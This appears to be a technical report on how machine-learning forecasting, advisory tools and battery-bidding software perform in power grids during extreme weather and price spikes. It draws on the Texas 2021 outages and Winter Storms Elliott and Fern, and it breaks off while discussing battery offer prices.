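# Reliability and resilience of AI-driven energy infrastructure in extreme price and demand events

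## How a power system stays in balance and where AI acts on it

AI-driven energy infrastructure is the part of an electric power system whose operation depends on machine learning. It includes software that forecasts demand, sells the output of batteries, advises control-room staff and, mostly in research so far, adjusts grid equipment directly. Its failures would do the most harm in extreme events, when price, demand or supply lies far outside its usual range. These events are short and rare, so the software's training data contain few of them. The harm from a wrong forecast, or from a battery that charges or discharges at the wrong time, depends on how the grid works.

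### Frequency and voltage

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators and batteries must supply as much power as customers draw at every instant. The system operator keeps supply and demand equal. In Texas, the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 percent of the state's demand and roughly 1,250 generating units, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

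A change in frequency is the first sign that supply and demand are out of balance. North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and the heavy rotors of conventional power stations turn in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the rotors give up some of their energy to cover the shortfall, so they slow down and frequency falls across the whole connected grid. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and frequency rises.

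How fast frequency falls depends on the energy stored in the rotors, which engineers call inertia. If supply suddenly drops by ΔP while the rotors hold kinetic energy E, frequency f at first changes at a rate of about

df/dt ≈ −f · ΔP / (2E)

When a grid's spinning generators store 300 gigawatt-seconds of energy, losing a 1,000-megawatt (MW) power station lowers frequency by 0.1 Hz each second. At 94 gigawatt-seconds, the level ERCOT treats as critical, the drop is about 0.32 Hz each second. Conventional generators typically take about 3.5 seconds to start responding, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and add no spinning mass, though batteries can inject power much sooner than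 a steam turbine can.

A power system corrects frequency changes in three layers. Within seconds, a local device on each generator, called a governor, senses the change in speed and raises or lowers output without any person or central computer. A central program then signals selected plants to adjust their output and bring frequency back to 60 Hz. After that, the operator starts more plants or calls on customers who have agreed to use less, which frees the first two layers to act again.

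Voltage is more local than frequency and can sag in one city while frequency stays normal across the grid. Voltage that is too low can lead to collapse, and voltage that is too high can break down insulation and damage equipment. Operators keep voltage in range largely with reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing net work. Air conditioners and other motor-driven equipment draw a lot of reactive power, so hot afternoons strain voltage more than cold mornings.

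### Reserves and the N−1 rule

A generator already running at full output cannot produce more when frequency falls. System operators therefore pay for reserve, which is capacity kept available to correct an imbalance. Some reserve comes from customers who can reduce their consumption. In Texas in 2021, large industrial customers could supply up to 60 percent of the main reserve by letting relays disconnect them automatically at 59.7 Hz.

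Operators size reserves with the N−1 rule, which requires a grid of N elements to stay within its limits on line loading, voltage, frequency and equipment after the sudden loss of any one element. In 1988, ERCOT set a stricter minimum reserve of 2,300 MW, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit, because its grid is small and not synchronised with neighbouring grids.

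The rule covers lines as well as power stations. Control-room software simulates one loss after another and lists the lines that would overload after each. The two system operators north and east of Texas run these simulations every two to six minutes. At 6:00 a.m. on February 16, 2021, one of them, MISO, declared an emergency because losing one high-voltage line would have put the region at risk. Ten minutes later it lost that line. MISO then cut the power flowing through its network to the neighbouring operator by about 4,300 MW, and the neighbour had to disconnect customers.

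N−1 covers losses one or two at a time, which is reasonable if failures are independent. Its known weakness is that it offers little protection against common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as a fuel supply.

### How dispatch sets the price

Dispatch is the set of instructions, renewed every few minutes, that tell generators, batteries and flexible loads how much power to produce or use. In the large US markets a program recalculates it every five minutes. Each seller i offers power at a price cᵢ, and the program chooses outputs pᵢ that

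minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ subject to Σ pᵢ = forecast demand,

while also keeping every line within its limits and enough capacity in reserve. The market price at a location is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour (MWh) there. If plant A offers 100 MW at $20, plant B offers 100 MW at $60 and demand is 150 MW, then B supplies the next unit, and both plants receive $60.

Prices fall below zero when the seller who would supply the next unit would rather pay to keep generating than stop. A wind farm that earns a $25 subsidy for every MWh makes money at any price above minus $25, and a coal plant may accept a loss overnight to avoid the cost of a restart.

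Suppose demand in the example rises to 201 MW. No offers remain to meet the extra demand, so the calculation cannot set a price. Most customers never see the wholesale price and cannot cut their use in response to it, so a rule has to set the price instead. Regulators estimate what an hour of lost supply costs the customers who lose it, known as the value of lost load, and use that estimate to set the price in a shortage. S&P Global reported that it was $9,000 per MWh in Texas in early 2021, which was also the price cap. A price that high is meant to reward owners of plants and batteries for being available in the few hours a year when supply runs short.

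### Emergency levels and the Texas storm of February 2021

When reserves run short, the operator moves through emergency levels that allow further measures. ERCOT has raised its thresholds since the storm. The table compares the levels that FERC and NERC recorded for 2021 with those in ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026).

| Level | Reserves in 2021 | Reserves or frequency in 2026 | Main measures in 2026 |
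|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 2,300 MW | below 2,500 MW | All available generation; imports of up to 1,220 MW; up to 2,184 MW from plants that can switch between grids |
| 2 | below 1,750 MW | below 2,000 MW, or below 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes | Public appeals; up to 1,000 MW from industrial customers; slightly lower voltage, worth 1,200–1,300 MW |
| 3 | below 1,430 MW | below 1,500 MW, or below 59.8 Hz at any time | Controlled outages |

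In a controlled outage, the operator orders utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Each utility's share of the cut is based on its past peak demand. ERCOT has done this four times: 500 MW in 1989, 1,000 MW in 2006, 4,000 MW in 2011 and 20,000 MW in 2021.

The last of these began on the night of February 14. Arctic air had pushed demand to a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m., and the system met it. Generators began to fail at about 10 p.m., and about 6,000 MW of capacity went offline in three hours. ERCOT declared level 1 at 12:15 a.m., level 2 at 1:07 and level 3 at 1:20, when it ordered the first 1,000 MW of outages.

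By then the grid was responding differently to generator losses. At 1:18 a.m. a unit producing only 133 MW tripped, and frequency dropped by 0.031 Hz because the generators still running had almost no headroom left. When a 23 MW unit tripped two minutes later, frequency fell 68 percent faster per 100 MW lost than it had the first time. FERC and NERC describe this measure as rough and still under development, and a 23 MW loss is small enough for noise to affect the result, but the faster drop is consistent with the lack of headroom. Inertia stayed above 250 gigawatt-seconds throughout, so it was not the cause.

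More than 3,000 MW of additional generation failed between 1:35 and 1:49. At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at about 17,000 MW of power stations. If the timer had run out, the relays would have disconnected those stations, and the whole Texas grid might have lost power. Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 Hz, at 1:54. Operators had ordered 8,500 MW of outages by 1:55, and frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after four minutes and 23 seconds.

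That saved the grid but did not bring the power stations back online. For more than two days an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable, almost fifteen times the reserve requirement. Frozen equipment caused 44 percent of the generator failures across the affected region, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused 31 percent. Some controlled outages made the fuel problems worse by cutting power to the gas facilities that supplied power stations. ERCOT could import little more than 1,200 MW, while its two neighbours together imported nearly 13,000 MW from milder regions and disconnected far fewer customers. *2021 Cold Weather*, a NERC presentation by Coleman, gives the duration of the Texas outages as 70.5 hours. More than 4.5 million people in the state lost power, and at least 210 people died during the event.

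Disconnected customers no longer count as demand, so the dispatch program started from a lower demand figure and could return a lower price during a blackout. On February 15, the state regulator ordered ERCOT to count the disconnected demand when it set prices, as ERCOT (2021) told market participants that day. The change took effect at 10:15 p.m. From then on, the order determined the price, and London Economics International later described ERCOT's adjustments to the price calculation as intentional.

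A second safeguard also failed. Once a generator's estimated earnings for the year passed a threshold, the cap was supposed to drop to $2,000 per MWh or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was greater. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2021) suspended this rule because gas had become so expensive. With gas above $180 per million British thermal units, the "low" cap would have exceeded the high one.

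ERCOT ended the controlled outages at 11:55 p.m. on February 17 but held the price at the maximum for another 32 hours. Mondaq's *More Polar Vortex 2021 Fallout and Texas Two Step* reports the market monitor's estimate that this added $16 billion in costs.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

People use reliability, robustness and resilience loosely, and the storm shows why it helps to distinguish them. In a November 2024 white paper on AI in system operations, NERC uses reliability to mean how well a system meets its operating requirements now. Robustness is how large a disturbance the system can withstand before it stops meeting them, and resilience is how well the system and its staff recover or adapt afterward.

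At 8 p.m. on February 14 the Texas grid was reliable in the sense that it was serving record demand. It was far from robust enough for the cold that followed. Its resilience was mixed, since operators restored frequency within minutes but full supply took days to return. The same distinctions apply to software. A forecasting model can be accurate this week, fail in weather ten degrees colder than any it was trained on, and still do little damage if staff notice and switch to a simpler method.

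### What AI does on the grid, and with how much authority

During the storm, pipes, valves and turbine blades failed, and human operators ordered the outages that contained the failure. Machine learning is now used in several of the tasks that were under strain that night. These uses differ in how much authority the software has and how quickly people must act to overrule it.

Forecasting has the least formal authority and works from minutes to days ahead. It usually uses supervised learning, which fits a model to past examples that pair inputs, such as temperature and hour of day, with the right answer, such as the demand that followed. By August 2025 ERCOT had deployed tools that predict the demand of large flexible loads and the state of charge of the batteries on its grid (the energy left in them, as a share of what they can hold). The tools forecast from two hours to a week ahead and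 average the results of seven models. ERCOT runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the average alone in those conditions.

Adoption elsewhere is patchy. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 percent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23 percent for daily operations such as demand forecasting. More recently, Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

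A forecast has no direct control over power stations, but it still affects their output. The five-minute dispatch program takes forecast demand as an input, so an error in the forecast changes how much power stations generate without anyone having decided to trust it.

The next use of AI is advising operators, with software proposing an action and a person deciding, usually within minutes. Much of the recent interest is in language models, which learn from large bodies of text to generate new text. In ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), system operators described modest uses, namely assistants that answer staff questions about procedures and company policy. Automated support for operating decisions was still at the stage of scoping research. A year later, ERCOT listed recommendations during emergencies, including when to disconnect customers, as a potential use, but warned that language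 models lack safety guardrails and do not respect physical principles. ERCOT was further along with a tool to flag faulty market prices, which was then in development. The existing hand-written rules had missed some errors for more than six months. PJM, the largest US system operator, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

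In automated bidding and dispatch, a program controls when a battery or a factory buys, stores or sells power under human supervision, often every few minutes and without anyone approving each decision. Some of these programs combine a forecast with conventional optimisation. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, here usually profit. Commercial use is growing. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) describes industrial sites, buildings and batteries that continuously adjust whether they generate, store, use or sell power, though its evidence is largely vendors' claims about their own products. The system operator's dispatch program is also automatic, but its rules are written out in full rather than learned from data.

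Direct control gives people the least opportunity to intervene. It covers devices that hold voltage and frequency or switch lines, on timescales from milliseconds to a few minutes. Governors and protective relays have done this for decades with fixed settings that an engineer can read. A learned controller, whose rule for choosing actions comes from data or simulation, might do it better on a grid with less inertia and more solar power. Learned control of transmission grids was still mainly research in 2026. ERCOT lists frequency and voltage control among the industry's possible applications of reinforcement learning, but describes no such use among the tools it runs. The World Economic Forum article states that AI systems can reroute flows in milliseconds, but it names no grid where one does.

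### Why average performance is a poor guide

Developers usually report how well such systems do on average, and an average over a year hardly registers a storm. The Texas outages lasted 70.5 hours, about 0.8 percent of 2021. Take a hypothetical demand forecast that is wrong by 2 percent in ordinary hours and by 20 percent in those. Its mean error for the year is

0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

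A competing forecast that is off by 2.2 percent in every hour of the year, including during the storm, scores slightly worse on this measure, but any operator would have preferred it on the night of February 14.

Earnings are just as concentrated in time. Texas keeps a running estimate of what a gas plant built for peak hours would earn in a year, per MW of capacity. S&P Global reported about $50,000 for 2020. By March 2, 2021, the total for that year was already above $717,000. A bidding program could perform well on almost every day of those two years and still lose its owner a large amount of money in one week.

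Training on more history can only partly prepare a model for extreme events. ERCOT notes that a model needs a large amount of data representing the situations it will face, but Texas has had only four controlled outages since 1989, and the last was five times the size of the one before. The data also become less reliable during an emergency. ERCOT found after the storm that some companies had been slow to update the reserve figures for their generators, so the number its operators were watching was partly out of date. Frozen instruments sent false readings that shut down working plants. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a gap between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. In Texas that night, there was such a gap in the weather, the grid's response to a lost generator, the sensor readings and the rule that set the price.

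## Forecasts of demand, weather and price in extreme events

Many power stations take hours or days to start, so system operators must decide what to run before they know how much power customers will use. They base that decision on forecasts, which tend to be least accurate in extreme weather, when operators have the least spare capacity to cover an error.

### From a weather forecast to a shortage

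A demand model uses forecasts of temperature, wind and cloud cover, along with the hour, the day of the week and recent consumption, to predict demand for each hour. The operator adds reserve to that prediction and orders enough plants to start up to meet the total, a step called commitment.

Grid operators may have to decide days in advance which power plants will run. Before a cold weekend in January 2026, gas plants in the PJM region had to arrange fuel for several days at once. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) explains that the operator had to choose by 9 a.m. on Friday, January 23, which of these plants would run until Tuesday morning. It expected demand over that period to peak at 147,347 MW at 8 a.m. that Tuesday, 95 hours after the deadline.

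Suppose an operator forecasts demand D̂ and commits capacity C. If demand turns out to be D, and plants with capacity O fail unexpectedly, supply falls short when

(D − D̂) + O > C − D̂

The right-hand side is the operator's planned margin, which forecast error and plant failures both use up. Severe cold tends to increase both, because heaters run harder while pipes and valves freeze, so an operator who treats the two as independent will plan too small a margin.

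### Winter Storm Elliott: forecasts too low

Winter Storm Elliott covered most of the eastern United States on December 23 and 24, 2022. Short-term and next-day demand forecasts for those two days were off by just under 10 percent on average, and most were too low, according to *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas*, a summary from MRO, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC.

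PJM's initial forecast for December 23, made days ahead, was 14 percent below the actual peak, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. A later forecast of about 127,000 MW was closer to actual demand of about 136,000 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM had expected 156,000 MW of capacity to be available, Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* reported. The forecast error reduced the expected margin of 29,000 MW by 9,000 MW.

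The next morning was worse. At 5:45 a.m. on December 23, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. on the 24th. That was roughly 11,000 MW too low, an error of 8.62 percent according to Sotkiewicz's *Winter Storm Elliot PJM Performance*. In the early hours of the 24th, 57,000 MW of generating capacity was out of service. More than 90 percent of the plants that tripped had given PJM less than an hour's notice or none.

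PJM kept its customers connected, but several utilities in the Southeast had to cut power to some of theirs. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that these controlled outages totaled more than 5,400 MW, the largest in the history of the eastern grid. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation had failed unexpectedly. In PJM, the failed capacity was about five times the forecast error, so a perfect demand forecast would not have prevented the emergency, though it would have given staff a day's warning that spare capacity would be low.

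Before the winter of Winter Storm Elliott, PJM studied scenarios that included demand with only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded and a gas pipeline disruption. It found enough generation in every case, according to its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). PJM acknowledges in the report that its capacity studies assumed the greatest risk would coincide with peak demand, which usually comes in summer.

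MRO attributes the low forecasts to wrong weather forecasts, changes in customer behaviour, and a lack of past data on extreme cold during a holiday. ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) also describes weather forecast errors in Texas, where forecasts changed significantly from one run to the next and then got the cold front's timing and strength wrong.

### Winter Storm Fern: forecasts too high

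During Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026, PJM's demand forecasts were instead too high. PJM forecast 147,000 MW for January 27, which would have broken its winter record of 144,000 MW, set a year earlier, but demand stayed below 140,000 MW. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, show that even the forecast made the evening before was 7.65 percent too high at the peak. The next day's forecast was 5.41 percent too high.

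PJM's average forecast error at the daily peak was 1.87 percent over the whole of January. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who once worked for the Texas regulator and for FERC, told S&P Global that forecasts should be judged by their misses rather than their average error.

Most of the error in the demand forecast for January 27 came from the weather forecast. PJM's effective temperature, which allows for wind, was 6°F higher than forecast five days earlier. PJM had attributed about 2,000 MW of its expected record to weather 2°F colder than on the previous record day. At that rate, 6°F of unexpected warmth accounts for about 6,000 MW of an error of at least 7,000 MW. This estimate is crude because demand does not change by the same amount with every degree.

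Closed schools and offices probably explain some of the rest. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., too late for that forecast to account for them. Demand then peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) also attributes lower-than-forecast demand in Texas to closures, and to cloud cover that kept some areas slightly warmer than expected.

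Part of the over-forecast may also have been deliberate. Miller (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern's Impacts on Power Markets*, argues that operators often have an incentive to forecast high. A shortage does cost far more than an idle plant, but the temperature error is large enough to explain most of PJM's miss.

In September 2026 FERC announced that its joint review with NERC had found no significant disruption to the electric or gas systems during that winter's storms. The review still listed better demand forecasting among the improvements to make.

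### Why learned models err in extremes

These errors do not show how well machine learning performed, because neither ERCOT's report on Fern nor PJM's January accuracy figures identify the type of model behind the forecasts. S&P Global reported that grid operators widely used Itron's forecasting software and that ERCOT set it aside during Elliott, which suggests staff were choosing between models as the storm developed. Wrong temperatures and late closure notices would have caused errors in both a hand-built formula and a neural network, though learned models also have weaknesses of their own.

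One difficulty in forecasting extreme events is the shortage of examples. A three-day storm supplies 72 hourly records, but they share the same weather, holiday and broken equipment, so they are closer to one example than to 72. Specific combinations of conditions are even rarer. A model's training data might include bitter cold on working days and mild weather at Christmas, but no bitter cold at Christmas.

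Extreme events can also push the inputs or the quantity being forecast outside the range of the training data, and the effect depends on the type of model. A random forest averages the outcomes of similar past hours, so it cannot forecast demand above the highest in its training data. Trained only on PJM's winters before Fern, it could not have forecast 147,000 MW. A neural network can forecast higher demand by extending the trend it fitted near the edge of the data, but that trend may be too steep if most heaters are already running at full power, or too shallow if heat pumps are about to switch on their electric backup.

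In both of these situations, the relationship between weather and demand may be intact, but the model has too little data about one part of it. When offices close, the relationship changes, and a temperature that used to result in 145,000 MW of demand now results in less. More data from past cold spells will not help unless the model also has an input that shows whether offices are closed. PJM says that growing remote work has made closures more common, so older storms are becoming a poorer guide to demand.

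Training tries to reduce a measure of error called the loss, which for many models is squared error. The common complaint that rare hours count for too little in the loss is only partly true of squared error. The hypothetical forecast from the previous section is wrong by 20 percent in the 0.8 percent of hours that make up a storm and by 2 percent otherwise. The storm contributes about 45 percent of the total squared error, so training would give it plenty of weight if the data included it.

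The larger problem is what a squared-error model is trying to predict. For any forecast a of an uncertain outcome Y,

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is smallest when a equals the mean, E[Y]. Suppose demand tomorrow has a 90 percent chance of being 130,000 MW and a 10 percent chance of being 145,000 MW. The best forecast by this measure is the mean, 131,500 MW, which leaves the operator 13,500 MW short one time in ten.

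Developers can instead train a model with quantile loss, which penalizes each megawatt of under-forecast by τ and each megawatt of over-forecast by 1 − τ. With τ = 0.95, the penalty for forecasting too low is 19 times the penalty for forecasting too high, so the model learns a level that demand should exceed only 5 percent of the time. In the example, that level is 145,000 MW.

Averages are even less informative for prices. In the earlier example of two plants with 200 MW between them, demand of 199 MW gives a price of $60 per MWh. At 201 MW, the shortage rule sets the price, which in Texas in early 2021 was $9,000. A 1 percent error in forecast demand can therefore change the price 150-fold. If the chance of a shortage is 5 percent, the mean price is $507, which will not occur in either case. A battery owner deciding whether to hold energy back needs to know both possible prices and their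 probabilities.

Day-ahead prices can also be inaccurate forecasts of real-time prices in extreme events. *Winter Storm Fern*, an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026), reports that power in PJM averaged $362 per MWh in the day-ahead market during the storm and $290 in real time.

### AI weather models on record heat

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison between machine learning and older methods. A conventional weather model solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere changes over time from decades of past weather, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor.

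Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with numerical weather prediction models on record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world. They found that the AI models underestimated how often records fell and how extreme they were, especially for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of the gap between the two types of model comes from comparing different kinds of forecast.

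The AI models in such comparisons mostly give a single forecast and train on squared error, so they predict the mean of the possible outcomes. They are usually compared with a single high-resolution run of the European weather centre's physics model, which describes one possible future and can overshoot. On record days, that run was hotter than the average of the centre's other runs more than 80 percent of the time. Evaluating forecasts only on record days favours a model that tends to predict too much heat, because it excludes the days when the model did so and no record was set.

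Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen with 56 members and WeatherNext2 with 64, against the European centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The test covered forecasts of land temperatures throughout 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead. They counted any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour as a record.

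| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, statistically corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in record probabilities, three days ahead | baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Actual records per record forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.94–0.96 | about 0.97 |

The second row uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). The corrected physics ensemble missed few records, partly because it forecast too many.

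The AI advantage was smaller at weather stations. Across 5,778 stations, 50–52 percent of heat records were hotter than any AI ensemble member forecast, compared with 62–63 percent for the physics ensemble.

The ranking also depends on the reference data used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the European centre's forecasts, which contain 795,818 record cases for 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appear in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better record probabilities three days ahead than either AI model. They trust the first reference more because it is newer and more detailed, and the station results support this choice.

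The better evidence favours AI ensembles for record heat. The study covers only one year, however, and it did not test extreme cold, so it provides little evidence about Elliott or Fern. Wessel and colleagues also do not settle whether AI models struggle beyond their training range, and they note that tropical cyclones and extreme rain may be too rare for a similar statistical test. Zhang and colleagues' finding still matters to a utility that feeds one AI temperature forecast into its demand model. If that forecast is a mean, it will understate the extremes whether or not the weather model is at fault.

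### Prediction intervals and their missing hours

An operator can plan for a range of demand instead of a single figure. Conformal prediction is a way to build such a range around the output of any forecasting model, using the model's past errors. The developer sets aside n past cases that played no part in training, records the absolute error of each forecast and sorts the errors by size. For an interval that should miss a share α of the time, the developer takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and calls it q. With 999 cases and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest error. The interval around a new forecast ŷ then satisfies

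P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α

The interval's coverage is the probability that it contains the outcome. The formula requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that its error is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. A storm unlike any in the sample does not meet this condition.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average over all cases. A 95 percent interval may miss 438 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and those could be the most extreme hours. It could miss every hour of a ten-day cold spell and still achieve 95 percent coverage for the year, provided it missed no more than 198 other hours.

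Forecasters can calibrate prediction intervals separately for severe cold, using only errors from similar days. A 95 percent interval then requires at least 19 comparable cases, and a 99 percent interval requires at least 99. Few regions have usable records of 19 independent severe cold spells. Counting each hour separately would give enough cases, but the hours of one storm are not exchangeable with those of the next.

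Another option is to widen the interval when the weather ensemble's forecasts differ more. The developer divides each past error by the ensemble's spread that day, finds q from these ratios, and multiplies it by today's spread. This method depends on how well the spread reflects the real uncertainty. In Wessel and colleagues' test, the physics ensemble was overconfident, and more so as the heat became more extreme. The AI ensembles would be useful here because their probabilities are better calibrated.

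A third approach, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the interval according to its recent record. After each hour t it updates the miss rate it aims for:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the setting by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Five misses in a row take it from 0.05 to 0.0025. A sixth makes it negative, and the interval becomes infinitely wide, which gives the operator no usable number.

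Over a long period, the share of outcomes that fall outside the interval settles near 5 percent even if conditions change, which ordinary conformal prediction cannot guarantee. But the interval is adjusted only after such misses occur, so an operator that forecasts all 24 hours of the next day at 1 p.m. enters the first day of a storm with an interval based on ordinary weather.

### What wider intervals cost

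Wider forecast intervals require more reserve. On a day with a peak of 130,000 MW, PJM's average January error of 1.87 percent is about 2,400 MW. Covering the 11,000 MW error during Elliott would take 8,600 MW more reserve than covering that average error. At Romero Luna's illustrative price of $200 per megawatt of reserve per hour, the extra reserve would cost about $413 million over ten days. Holding it all year would cost about 36 times as much, which is a reason to widen the intervals only when necessary.

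The bill could be much larger if the reserve requirement also raised energy prices. Romero Luna calculates that a $200 increase in the energy price would have added $5.9 billion to costs over the ten days of Fern he studied. He assumes that energy prices rise dollar for dollar with reserve prices, and says a proper estimate would require PJM to rerun its market simulation.

PJM's actual precautions during Fern were expensive too. It committed gas plants days ahead and asked the owners of about 90 oil-fired units to save their fuel for the forecast peaks. Over the ten days, plants received $805 million in uplift, which compensates them for costs that market prices do not cover. Romero Luna attributes the need for early commitments mainly to loose rules for plants that receive capacity payments. Some of these plants cannot start below 10°F or need 48 hours to start. He also credits PJM's more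 cautious approach since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of that storm to about 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern. Equipment failures fell by a smaller proportion, from 28,000 MW to 18,000 MW.

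## Battery dispatch and bidding during price spikes

Grid batteries reach full output within seconds, but they soon run out. Batteries in Texas typically discharged for one to two hours in the evening before they needed to recharge, according to The Texas Tribune's *As brutal heat tests Texas' power grid* (2023). Owners therefore have to choose which hours to sell in, and software often makes that choice from a price forecast. These choices now matter to whole grids. Energy GPS's *Record-Breaking Holiday Week* (2026) reports that California's batteries discharged close to 13,000 MW on July 9, 2026. That is more than a quarter of the peak demand California's system operator recorded in 2024.

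### The bidding loop

Bidding software repeats the same steps every few minutes in a real-time market, or once a day in a day-ahead market. It forecasts prices for the coming hours, ideally as several possible price paths with a probability for each. It then estimates what the energy in the battery would earn if kept for later. It uses that estimate to build bids that pair a quantity with a price, such as "sell 4 MWh if the price is at least $90". The system operator's dispatch program accepts or rejects the bids and sends back an instruction. The software then updates the battery's state of charge.

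For example, an 8 MW, 32 MWh battery that loses 15 percent of the energy over a full charge-discharge cycle loses about 8 percent each way. Five minutes at full output delivers 0.67 MWh but takes 0.72 MWh out of the battery, which lowers its state of charge by 2.3 percentage points.

Errors in battery dispatch and bidding carry forward in a way that forecast errors alone do not. A battery that sold all its energy at 6 p.m. because of a wrong demand forecast is still empty at 7 p.m., even if the forecast is right by then.

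### The optimisation and its learned replacement

Buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive is called battery arbitrage. Let λₜ be the price in hour t, cₜ the energy the battery buys, dₜ the energy it sells and eₜ the energy it holds at the end of the hour. If future prices were known, the software would

maximise Σ λₜ(dₜ − cₜ)

subject to

eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + ηcₜ − dₜ/η

0 ≤ eₜ ≤ E, 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ P, 0 ≤ dₜ ≤ P

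Here E is the battery's capacity, P is the most energy it can charge or discharge in an hour, and η is its efficiency in each direction. The battery also cannot charge and discharge at the same time. With a round-trip efficiency of 85 percent, an owner who buys at $50 per MWh has to sell above $58.82 to make money.

Future prices are uncertain, so the software maximises expected revenue. To do this it needs an estimate of v, the value of one more stored MWh, which plays the same role in its decisions as fuel cost does for a gas plant. The battery sells when the price is above v/η and charges when it is below ηv, where η is the efficiency of charging and of discharging. Between those prices it sits idle. If v is $100, for example, it sells above $108 and charges below $92. A forecast that underestimates the probability of price spikes makes v too low, so the battery sells too soon.

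Reinforcement learning can replace both the forecast and the optimisation with one trained network. *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (Tapia, Castellano and colleagues, 2025) describes a bidder of this kind. Its input, called the state, is the stored energy, the hour, the current price sorted into bins, and whether the battery has stopped trading for the day. It can charge, discharge, wait or stop. The reward for each action is the money made or spent, with a penalty if the stored energy is outside a target range at the end of the day.

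The network learns a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Training moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. In use, the software takes the action with the highest Q. It never calculates v, so an engineer cannot simply look up what the software assumes about spikes.

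This design would have two problems in an extreme event. The highest price bin has no upper limit, so if it starts at $500, the network receives the same input at $500 as at $5,000. Training also draws each hour's price independently, although real shortages usually last for several hours, so the network cannot learn that a spike at 6 p.m. makes another at 7 p.m. more likely. Developers can avoid both problems by using wider bins and real price sequences, as long as those sequences contain spikes.

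### Selling too early

Suppose a full one-hour battery can sell now at $100 per MWh, or wait for an hour that will pay $5,000 with probability p and $50 otherwise. It cannot recharge in between. Ignoring losses, waiting pays if

5,000p + 50(1 − p) > 100

which means p must exceed 50/4,950, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose the true probability is 5 percent but the model estimates 0.5 percent. The software sells because the estimated value of waiting is $74.75, when the true value is $297.50. The owner gives up $197.50 per MWh on average, and the battery is empty in the one case in 20 when the spike arrives. The harm to the grid is larger if many batteries run on similar forecasts.

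Overestimating the probability costs much less than underestimating it. If the true probability is 0.5 percent and the model estimates 5 percent, the software waits and loses $25.25 on average.

A bidder that makes the expensive mistake of selling early is slow to learn from experience. In 19 cases out of 20, selling early earns $50 more than waiting would have, so the bidder's record looks good. There is a 36 percent chance that 20 comparable evenings would include no spike.

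### Why batteries ask for high prices

In practice, battery operators often appear to do the opposite and hold out for high prices. In California in 2024, the average battery offer to sell was $230 per MWh above the day-ahead price, up from $145 the year before. That resembles withholding, in which a seller keeps supply off the market to push prices up.

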